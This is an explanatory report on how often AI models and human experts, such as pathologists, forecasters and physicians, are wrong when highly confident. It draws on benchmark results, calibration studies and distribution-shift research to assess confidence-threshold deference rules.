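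Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on true/false trivia shows that a confidence threshold can fail to filter a model's answers. The model got 15% of the answers wrong, with a mean confidence of 99.35%. The mean could not have been that high if more than 13% of its answers had been below 95%, even with every other answer at 100%. A 95% threshold would therefore have accepted at least 87% of its answers.

#### LifeEval

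Question sets differ in subject and style as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. It gives a model a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and the model predicts their age at death. The model also states the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the task harder.

LifeEval has no answer key to get wrong, because US life tables give the true chance. For a guess k and a range of r years, with a person of sex s who has reached age a, it is

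p(k, r | a, s) = Σ Sᵢ(a, s) × qᵢ(s), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance of living to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it.

The models stated 34.2% confidence on average for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true chance was 92.0%. From the easiest version to the hardest, stated confidence fell by 46 percentage points while the true chance fell by 82. Psychologists have long known about the same hard-easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise, since confidence only partly follows changes in difficulty.

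As questions got harder, overconfidence rose much more slowly in models that reason at length before answering. On a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and 1 means that it does not adjust at all, the five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the other six averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, scored 0.996, so its confidence barely responded to the width of the range.

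Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues dropped every response with any sign of it, but this left only 35 to 45 questions for each of those three models. With those responses removed, GPT-o3's score on the same scale rose from 0.19 to 0.41. This makes the advantage of reasoning models less certain than the averages suggest.

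The models also tended to give round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidences from the non-reasoning models and 61% of those from the reasoning models were multiples of 5%. Because 95% is one of these multiples, a rule that accepts answers "above 95%" could accept far fewer than one that accepts "95% or higher", so a team should specify which it means.

The hard-easy effect is a reason to count confident errors on cases as hard as those the model will face in use. A team that tested its model mostly on easy cases could measure a low rate of confident errors, or even find underconfidence, and then see a much higher rate on hard cases.

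#### Medical specialties

Boie and colleagues gave six models 100 multiple-choice exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties and asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Averaged over the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Accuracy was also highest for skin and lowest for social and preventive medicine. The hard-easy effect would predict this pattern, but Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so the subject itself may also matter.

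The most accurate model was not the best calibrated:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone produces some calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 100 answers with 90% confidence, its accuracy would differ from 90% by about 2.4 points on average. The ECE ignores whether accuracy is too high or too low, so averaging over six models does not remove this error. The 0.041 for skin may be partly noise, but 0.141 is too large for chance to explain.

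The study doesn't report how often models were wrong when confident, and 100 questions would be too few to establish that the rate is low. Even if a model gave 100 confident answers in a specialty and all were correct, its true error rate on such answers could still be 3%.

### Current frontier models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a useful source on the leading models of late 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and each model takes it once. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect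 or not attempted.

With c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the benchmark's main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Readers can often calculate the share of attempted answers that are wrong, though none of these figures gives it directly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It therefore attempted about 91% of the questions, and about 13% of those answers (12 / 91) were wrong. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 12% to 14%. The calculation also ignores partly correct answers.

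Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a hallucination rate of only 4%, but this is the share of incorrect responses among only the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. On that measure, Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 12/21, or 57%. Fable 5.2 usually gives an answer even when it does not know it, while Gemini 4 almost always declines or gives a partial answer.

The share of Gemini 4's attempted answers that are wrong depends on its accuracy. With a hallucination rate of 4%, 1.7% of its attempted answers would be wrong at an accuracy of 70%, and 8.5% at an accuracy of 30%. Its attempted answers would be more reliable than Fable 5.2's unless its accuracy was below about 21%. But a low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%.

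AA-Omniscience measures willingness to answer. The models give no confidence percentages with their answers, so nobody can apply a 95% threshold or check calibration. The instruction to answer only if confident doesn't specify how confident a model should be. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure may be following the instruction, but many of its answers would fall below the invented team's threshold. The 13% for Fable 5.2 is therefore not an estimate of its error rate when it is at least 95% confident.

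These error rates have fallen quickly. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a top net score of 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its accuracy was 36%, which implies that about 46% of its attempted answers were wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions and got 67.2% right. About a quarter of its attempted answers were wrong. The 13% for Fable 5.2 comes from the revised question set, but the revision is unlikely to have made the model look better, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and most models' scores fell.

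Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, must state their confidence in their answers. Phan and colleagues, who published the exam in early 2025, found calibration errors above 70% in models that got only a small share of the questions right. Those results no longer describe the leading models. Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, so that model's average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 41 points, even if it claimed to be certain of every answer. The true gap could be far smaller.

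### Why models guess

Jackson and colleagues based their net score on an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will get models that guess.

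A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model with a chance q of being right expects q − k(1 − q) points from answering. This is positive only if

q > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes answering raise a model's expected score. The net score of AA-Omniscience uses k = 1, meaning a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. To make a model answer only when it is at least 95% sure, a wrong answer would have to lose 19 points for each point a right answer earns.

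Whether Claude Fable 5.1 is an improvement on Fable 5 depends on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis, the newer model attempted a larger share of the questions it did not get right, and its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The published rates imply that its wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 points, from 22.0% to 23.8% of questions. The net score stayed level. Fable 5.1 would count as an improvement under a score with no penalty, but it would be a step back for a team that loses more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one.

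The incentive account fits one of the results from Tülu 3. In its last stage of training, a program rewarded answers that it could verify, and confident errors rose from 621 to 852. But an incentive to guess does not by itself explain high confidence in the guesses. The questions in Huang and colleagues' main comparison asked for a name and offered no chance to abstain, so both base and post-trained models had to guess when they lacked the answer. The base models mostly gave their guesses low probabilities, while the post-trained models often gave theirs 0.95 or more. DPO could explain that change, because it constantly trains the model to widen the gap between two responses.

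The two accounts are compatible, since scoring without penalizing wrong answers can explain why a model answers when it should abstain, and post-training can explain why it gives that answer a high probability. People's preferences may contribute to both. Huang and colleagues suggest that people prefer assertive responses and so reward them in training. Michael and colleagues raise the same possibility for stated confidence, but neither study tested it.

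Penalizing wrong answers would not be enough to make a model's stated confidence match its chance of being right. If the score depends only on the answer, a model can call a 20% guess 99% certain without lowering its score. The score must also depend on the stated confidence, as the Brier score does. For an answer given with confidence p, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. At q = 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.16 for stating 20% and about 0.78 for stating 99%.

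## How often human experts are wrong when certain

The hypothetical team's rule sends 4,000 cases a month to reviewers, who can also be certain and wrong. If they were certain about 3,000 of those cases and wrong on 4% of them, they would add 120 confident errors to the model's 180. The team can measure the reviewers' rate of confident errors the same way it measures the model's, if reviewers record their confidence with each answer.

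### Pathologists

In *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* (Evans, Kimani and colleagues, 2024), 16 pathologists from six UK hospital departments diagnosed tissue samples and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They made 765 errors that would probably have changed a patient's treatment, and 514 of those had the top confidence score. Four pathologists covered each of four specialties: breast, gut, skin and kidney. Each diagnosed every case in their specialty twice, six weeks apart, once with a microscope and once on a screen. The 2,024 cases yielded 16,187 diagnoses with a confidence score. The pathologists settled the correct diagnoses in consensus meetings, and an independent team decided which errors would probably have affected treatment.

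Those 514 errors are 67% of the important errors but only 3.2% of all diagnoses. The error rate for confident diagnoses depends on how many diagnoses had a score of 7. Evans and colleagues write that "a large majority" did. If this means more than half, between 3.2% and 6.4% of top-score diagnoses were wrong. The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. The pathologists were less confident when they were wrong, which suggests that the top score was more common among all diagnoses than among the important errors. If so, the error rate for top-score diagnoses was below the 4.7% for all diagnoses.

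Even without the missing number, the 67% limits how well the scores could have separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. Two thirds of the errors had the highest possible score, 7, so a right diagnosis could at best tie with them. If every right diagnosis had also scored 7, the AUROC would have been 0.66, and if any had scored less, it would have been lower.

Low scores were rare but informative. The pathologists gave 35 diagnoses a score of 1 to 3, and the published percentages imply that 15 (43%) contained a clinically important error. But those 15 are 2% of the 765 errors, so a hospital that sought second opinions only on these cases would have missed the other 750. Only six of the 16 pathologists ever gave a score that low, so the scores partly reflect how individuals use the scale.

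Top-score errors varied widely by specialty, making up 5.1% of gut diagnoses, 3.5% of breast, 1.8% of skin and 0.2% of kidney diagnoses, although the researchers classed every kidney case as difficult. Evans and colleagues suggest that kidney specialists are used to needing clinical details and further tests before committing to a diagnosis. The gut specialists were the most confident. They also had less information than the others because the study gave them only the standard stain, which may explain some of their errors, such as missed microorganisms.

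Some of the 514 errors are arguably differences of opinion. Of the confident diagnostic errors in gut samples, 14% involved calling a sessile serrated lesion a hyperplastic polyp, and pathologists often disagree about the boundary between the two. Others were clear mistakes. One pathologist called the same breast cancer benign on both readings, with full confidence each time, so a second reading by the same person did not catch the error. In two diagnoses, pathologists missed a lymphoma in a lymph node. In ordinary practice a colleague or an extra stain might have revealed it, but Evans and colleagues point out that a highly confident pathologist might not have asked for either.

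### Answers that people call certain

A confidence score of 7 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. Psychologists have run more precise tests by asking people for probabilities. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes the best-known experiments, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1977. People answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the chance that each answer was right. When they said 100%, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

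In case the participants had misunderstood percentages, a second experiment asked them to judge which of two causes of death was more common and to give their confidence as odds. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1% of the time, but they were wrong 27% of the time. Neither a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability nor the chance to bet money removed the overconfidence. Of 19 people, 13 agreed to bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and 12% of those answers were wrong. If the odds had been accurate, at most 2% would have been wrong.

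Unlike these experiments, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' predictions since 1968, tests professional judgment. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the survey divides possible values of inflation into ranges and asks each economist for the probability of each range. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. According to The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024), the economists were on average 53% confident but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time. This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because many economists forecast the same figure and one surprise can make them all wrong.

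Geopolitical forecasters did much better. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. The 344 questions came from a US intelligence research agency and asked, for example, whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The forecasters' average confidence was 65.4% and their accuracy was 63.3%, a gap of 2.1 points (the abstract gives the overconfidence as 3%).

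The gap was much wider among the most confident forecasts. Those at 95% came true 90% of the time, but those at 100% came true 84% of the time. A rule that accepted only forecasts at 100% would therefore have been wrong more often than one that accepted only forecasts at 95%. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened.

| Who answered | Confidence | Share wrong |
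|---|---|---|
| UK pathologists | 7 out of 7 | 3.2% to 6.4% |
| People judging causes of death | Odds of 10,000 to 1 or longer | 10% to 15% |
| People answering general-knowledge questions | 100% | 15% to 30% |
| Geopolitical forecasters | 100% | 16% |
| Economists | 100% | About 33% |

The pathologists' rate is the lowest mainly because they were rarely wrong overall. Over 95% of their diagnoses had no clinically important error, and among those given the top confidence score, the share was at most 96.8%. The economists' accuracy rose from 23% to about 67% when they were completely certain. Their certainty was therefore more informative than the pathologists', but far less safe to act on.

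### Physicians on easy and hard cases

Physicians' confidence falls only slightly when cases are harder. When 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases online, they got 55.3% of the easier ones right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. If 6.4 out of 10 means a 64% chance of being right, their confidence on the harder cases exceeded their accuracy by 58 percentage points. More confident physicians also asked for fewer further tests. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) connects overconfidence with premature closure, in which a physician stops considering other diagnoses too early.

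Extra information can make overconfidence worse. Plous describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which 32 psychologists and students read one man's case history in four parts and answered the same multiple-choice questions about him after each part. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time, with an average confidence of 33%. As they read on, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not increase significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. In the forecasting tournament, by contrast, confidence and accuracy rose together as more information came in. A team that gives its reviewers longer files should check whether the reviewers' accuracy rises along with their confidence.

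### Whether feedback makes the difference

Some professionals are well calibrated. Plous compares weather forecasters, whose predictions of rain matched the weather almost perfectly, with physicians diagnosing pneumonia, who were substantially overconfident. Like the forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. Many psychologists attribute this to feedback, because all three well-calibrated groups regularly learn whether they were right.

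The economists don't fit this explanation well, since they also receive regular feedback. Their feedback may come too slowly, however. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain learns the result within a day, while someone who forecasts next year's inflation waits a year or more and may have forgotten their reasoning by then.

The tournament allows a closer test. Moore and colleagues sent forecasters updated accuracy scores whenever a question closed, once the first ten had closed. If this feedback had taught them calibration, those with three years' experience should have been better calibrated than newcomers. They were not, and calibration was good from the start. What did help was an hour of training before the first forecast. It told people to consider how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to beware of overconfidence. The researchers assigned both training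 and teamwork at random:

| | Overconfidence without training | Overconfidence with training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Working in a team | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |

The benefit of training lasted all year. Moore and colleagues suspect that feedback helped preserve it, but they cannot test this with the tournament's data because every forecaster received feedback. The forecasters were also unusual. Most spent several hours a week on the task for little money, and 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

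Kuhn and colleagues gave 12 written cases to 69 Dutch doctors in their first year of training as general practitioners. They randomly assigned 34 of the doctors to see the correct diagnosis after each case, while the other 35 did not see it. The doctors scored 42% on average, with partial credit for partly correct diagnoses. Feedback made no significant difference to their calibration. On cases they diagnosed correctly, the doctors who received feedback were more underconfident than the others.

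The ratings also suggest that feedback didn't help the doctors tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Without feedback, average confidence on a nine-point scale was 6.49 for correct diagnoses and 5.30 for incorrect ones, a difference of 1.19. With feedback, the figures were 5.90 and 5.11, a difference of 0.79. Kuhn and colleagues think that seeing their mistakes may have made the doctors more cautious about every case, including those they got right. The trial was short, with twelve cases in one session, and the doctors learned only the right diagnosis, not where their reasoning had gone wrong.

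An earlier experiment found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the participants may have settled on a high confidence rating and kept to it, which works well when nearly every diagnosis is right. That would improve calibration but not ranking. Prompt feedback may be necessary for good calibration, but these trials give little reason to expect that a team can correct reviewers' overconfidence just by telling them the right answers.

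### Noise and the choice of questions

Part of this overconfidence could arise without any tendency to overrate oneself. Suppose half of a reviewer's cases are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 65% chance. The reviewer knows these figures but mistakes an easy case for a hard one, or the reverse, one time in five. The accuracy of the reviewer's answers is then:

at a stated 95%: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%

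at a stated 65%: 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 95% = 71%

Average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so the reviewer is not overconfident overall. But the answers given at 95% confidence are right only 89% of the time, because they include some hard cases. The same mistakes produce a hard-easy effect, with average confidence above accuracy on the hard cases (71% against 65%) and below it on the easy ones (89% against 95%). Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to this kind of noise, and statisticians call it regression to the mean. At 100% confidence, noise can only produce overconfidence, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

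With noise of this kind, average confidence still matches average accuracy over a full mix of cases. The noise does not by itself explain why economists were 53% confident but right 23% of the time, unless economic forecasting is much harder than most of the judgments they make.

A separate problem is that the choice of questions can make people look overconfident. The psychologist Gigerenzer developed a theory of when overconfidence and the hard-easy effect appear, disappear or reverse. Quiz writers may favour questions with surprising answers, such as which of two cities is larger when the more famous one is smaller. People who assume that famous cities are large will then be confidently wrong more often than they would be on randomly drawn pairs of cities, for which their confidence may be well justified.

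Moore and colleagues cite evidence that overconfidence shrinks as the task becomes more like everyday life, but they also cite researchers who maintain that it does not go away. Plous reports overconfidence of 10% to 15% in more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and others' behaviour, which were not trick questions. The tournament's sponsor deliberately made its questions difficult by avoiding events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. In the pathology study, 28.5% of cases were at least moderately difficult.

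The two objections have different consequences for a deference rule. Even if noise explains the extra errors, a team that accepted every answer the imaginary reviewer rated at 95% would have 11% of them wrong instead of the expected 5%. The choice of questions, though, limits how far any published rate applies elsewhere.

### Experts and models on the same cases

Few researchers have tested people and current models on the same cases and recorded how confident both were. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three dermatologists reviewed each photograph, and three AI models gave diagnoses and rated their confidence in them. The models' more confident diagnoses were more likely to match one that a dermatologist had listed, but all three models were overconfident by this measure. Their confidence in their first choice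 was nearly the same whether the dermatologists had found a case easy or hard. A clinic that referred patients only when a model reported low confidence would therefore miss cases that the dermatologists were unsure about.

The comparison uses the dermatologists' diagnoses as the answer key. A model counts as right if any of the three dermatologists listed its diagnosis, so the data cannot show which was wrong when a model and the panel disagree, or how often the dermatologists were confidently wrong. The pathology study has a milder form of this problem, because the pathologists who made the diagnoses also set the answer key by agreement.

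In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o adjusted their confidence to difficulty less than people do in psychological studies. Telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its confidence but not its accuracy. Asking for the confidence first and the answer in a separate prompt reduced overconfidence and made the models respond to difficulty more as people do. All three models date from 2024, and the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested later followed difficulty much more closely. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) planned a direct test that asks people and models for a range of possible values with probabilities. A forecaster counts as too certain if that range is narrower than the true one.

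Until such results exist, comparing published rates for experts and models gives little evidence about which is safer. Post-trained Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 26% of its confident answers in one test, and the UK pathologists on at most 6.4%, but the model was recalling obscure facts while the pathologists were doing their usual work. The confidence scales also differ, so a 7 on a seven-point scale, a stated 95% and a token probability of 0.95 may not mean the same degree of certainty. Experts in a study also usually lack the colleagues and further tests they would use at work.

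Even inside one organisation, comparing the error rates of reviewers and a model is unfair if the reviewers see only the cases routed to them. The invented team's model is wrong on 3% of the 6,000 answers the team accepts and on 25% of the 4,000 that go to reviewers. A reviewer who got 10% of those 4,000 wrong would look worse than the model's 3% but would make 600 fewer errors than the model on the same cases. For a fair comparison, the team has to have reviewers answer a random sample of all 10,000 cases blind, giving each answer a confidence from 0 to 100%. It can then count confident errors for the reviewers and the model against the same answer key, which should come from someone who took no part in the test.

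## Whether confident errors gather where the data have changed

To find out whether confident errors gather in one group of cases, a team can compare the group's share of confident errors with its share of confident answers. Dividing the first share by the second gives a clustering ratio, which is 1 if the group has errors in proportion to its size. Suppose that 600 of the invented team's 6,000 confident answers each month come from a new record format, and that they contain 120 of the 180 errors:

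clustering ratio = (120 / 180) / (600 / 6,000) = 6.7

As in the earlier example of one error-prone subject, the confident error rate is 20% in the group and 1.1% elsewhere. The ratio is the group's rate divided by the overall rate of 3%. Its maximum depends on the size of the group, so the team should report the two rates as well. Here the maximum is 10, which the ratio would reach if all 180 errors were in the new format.

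Strong clustering is detectable even in a small sample. Suppose the team graded 300 confident answers and found nine errors, six of them in the new format, which made up a tenth of the answers. If errors were spread evenly, six or more of the nine would fall in that format less than once in 10,000 samples, so chance would be a poor explanation. But two or more would fall there in 23% of samples, so finding two would be weak evidence of clustering. The team should also choose its groups before grading, since among 50 groups a few will look bad by chance.

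Accuracy alone can't show whether confident errors gather where the data have changed, because a fall in accuracy doesn't affect accepted answers if confidence falls with it. Suppose the new format accounts for 1,000 cases a month and the model gets 300 of them wrong, for an accuracy of 70%. Suppose also that 600 of its answers are above the confidence threshold. If 120 of those 600 are wrong, the error rate among confident answers is 20%. If only 6 are wrong, the rate is 1%, slightly better than elsewhere, even though accuracy is the same.

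A high ratio shows where the errors are, but not why they occur. The new format may differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. It may contain kinds of cases that were always rare in the training data. Or its cases may be difficult even for a model trained on many similar ones.

### Why a model can be confident about unfamiliar cases

A classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among the labels it knows, even when none of them is right, so it gives a wrong answer to a new kind of input. It could still show low confidence by giving ten labels 10% each, but in practice it often gives one label a high probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports tests of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence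 was 95% on ordinary test photographs and still 80% on pictures of house numbers.

They also proved that for a common type of network, confidence can approach 100% as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network made of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for label k is a linear function of the input x:

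fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Now multiply x by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't come back to it. There are only finitely many, so the line must eventually stay in one region for good. From there on, the score for label k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, and the label with the largest vₖ · x pulls further ahead as α grows. Its softmax confidence is

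1 / (1 + Σ exp[α(vⱼ − vₖ) · x + aⱼ − aₖ]), summed over the other labels j

Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence approaches 1. For two labels whose scores have slopes of 2 and 1 and no constants, the confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5. The proof requires that no two labels have the same v in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Recalibrating by dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't prevent the effect, because a larger α cancels out the division.

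The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it assumes inputs can grow without limit and pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until the CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images. Extra training to keep its confidence low on noise reduced that share to 3.4%. The theorem also does not cover most current language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

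Shortcuts can cause confident errors much closer to the training data. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues imagine a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

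Errors of this kind should come in clumps, and the researchers designed a search that exploits this. It uses only the confident answers and needs no access to the model's workings or training data. The first step sorts the answers into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. The second step draws one case from each group and asks a person for the right label, then repeatedly samples from the group with the best combination of errors found so far and remaining uncertainty. In a test on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the search soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and mostly avoided white cats.

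Across four datasets, the confident errors were spread less evenly over the groups than over random groups of the same sizes, with entropy, a measure of evenness, 32% to 37% lower. This is good evidence of clustering, but in three of the datasets Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the gaps by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data. The gap in the fourth was more natural, because the model had trained on reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books. The confidence threshold was the usual 0.65, far below the invented team's.

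Newer models can avoid some shortcuts. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports results for several models on HANS, a test made of sentence pairs that a superficial reader would get wrong. For example, "If the train left, Anna missed it" contains the words "the train left" but does not imply that it did. On pairs of this type, the two models with under a billion parameters were right only 16% to 21% of the time, and their calibration error on the whole test rose to about 0.18. All the models with at least 3 billion parameters scored between 89% and 94% on the whole test. An ordinary test of the same skill did not reveal the problem, since one of the two small models had the highest accuracy of any model on it, 96%.

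### Changed images, sites and equipment

The standard early study of confidence under shift is by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. As the distortion increased, both accuracy and calibration got worse under every method they tried. The table gives the ECE on the distorted CIFAR-10 images:

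| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Dividing scores by a constant chosen on ordinary images | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Averaging ten separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

The simple correction that Guo and colleagues recommended still helped on these images, but much less under heavy distortion. It made calibration worse for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. Averaging the predictions of several networks (an ensemble) did best on most measures. Even with the best method, more than 35% of predictions at 90% confidence or above were wrong when the researchers tested classifiers on a mixture of bacteria, some of which were not in the training data. That figure depends on the share of unfamiliar bacteria in the mixture, since every prediction about them is wrong by definition.

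More recent image models have the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 pretrained models on them. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Almost every model became overconfident, and they concluded that sending low-confidence images to people could not remove the confident errors.

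Pretraining on satellite images did not keep the models well calibrated under cloud. On clean images, those models were about as accurate and as well calibrated as models pretrained on everyday photographs. On two datasets where every model received the same colour channels, moderate cloud raised the average calibration error (ECE) to 0.44 for the satellite models and 0.25 for the others. Calibration on clean images also barely predicted calibration under cloud, as the two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. A team that expects its data to change therefore can't pick the safest model from ordinary test results.

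Ensembles did not solve the problem for Lehmann and colleagues, which seems to conflict with the 2019 result from Ovadia and colleagues. But the networks in Lehmann's ensembles shared one pretrained model and differed only in the final layer, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained each whole network separately. Networks that share nearly all their layers are likely to make the same mistakes.

Confident errors can be very common on other equipment. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), which concerns software that identifies radio transmitters by small peculiarities in their signals, reports that 39.6% of high-confidence identifications were wrong under changed conditions. Without the same rate for familiar conditions, we can't tell whether the change made confident errors more common, or by how much, but no team could accept such answers unchecked.

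There is little direct evidence from medicine. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tests a cancer detector on tissue slides from a different hospital system, alongside artificially altered images. It measures how far accuracy at each level of coverage falls short of what a perfect ranking of the answers would give. This gap widened as the shift grew, so leaving out the least confident answers removed fewer of the errors. A hospital would still need to count confident errors on its own slides, because the gap does not give the error rate above any particular confidence threshold.

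### Other languages, rare facts and later events

Translation allows a cleaner test than cloud or noise, because it changes the wording and keeps the facts. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put trivia questions to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and in Marathi, an Indian language. Three native speakers also wrote 201 questions about local events from Marathi news. After answering, each model stated the chance that its answer was right:

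| Model | ECE, trivia in English | ECE, same trivia in Marathi | ECE, local Marathi facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Changing the language made no real difference for GPT-5.4 and a modest one for Claude. The local facts made calibration clearly worse for both models. AUROC also fell, from 0.703 to 0.616 for Claude but only from 0.606 to 0.579 for GPT-5.4.

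Rarity may be only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues also found that confident errors peak on less popular entities, but Kale warns that the local questions differ from the trivia in several ways besides being local. One question asks which city a party leader was touring in 2023. Few people would remember that, and a politician may tour many cities in a year, so the question is difficult and perhaps ambiguous as well as rare.

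A comparison of Chinese and English also suggests that language by itself is a minor cause. In *FIRMCORE*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether and how pairs of companies could usefully work together, giving them the same company profiles in both languages. Switching from Chinese to English raised the share of fully correct answers by 11 percentage points for one model, lowered it by 5 for another and changed it by about 1 for a third. Qwen3.6-Max gave the same wrong answer in both languages for about a quarter of the pairs, so those errors probably did not come from the wording.

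Calibration can also hold up when the subject changes. In *CALIBER* (2026), two models trained to give better confidence estimates on maths problems also became better calibrated on general trivia and difficult science questions. The improvement was incomplete, and calibration remained a problem on a harder set of factual questions.

Kale's study does not cover events after training, because all its local facts predate the models' training cut-offs. When someone new takes over a public office after the cut-off, the question of who holds it looks the same as before. The model may have seen the old answer thousands of times, so neither rarity nor unusual wording would lower its confidence. A test for this needs questions whose answers have changed since training, mixed with similar questions whose answers have stayed the same.

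### Confident errors on familiar data

Confident errors also occur when the data have not changed. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, studied models that predict whether students will pass a university course. They tested each model on randomly chosen students from the same course used to train it, so there was no shift in time, place or subject. They still found enough confident errors to call them a serious issue.

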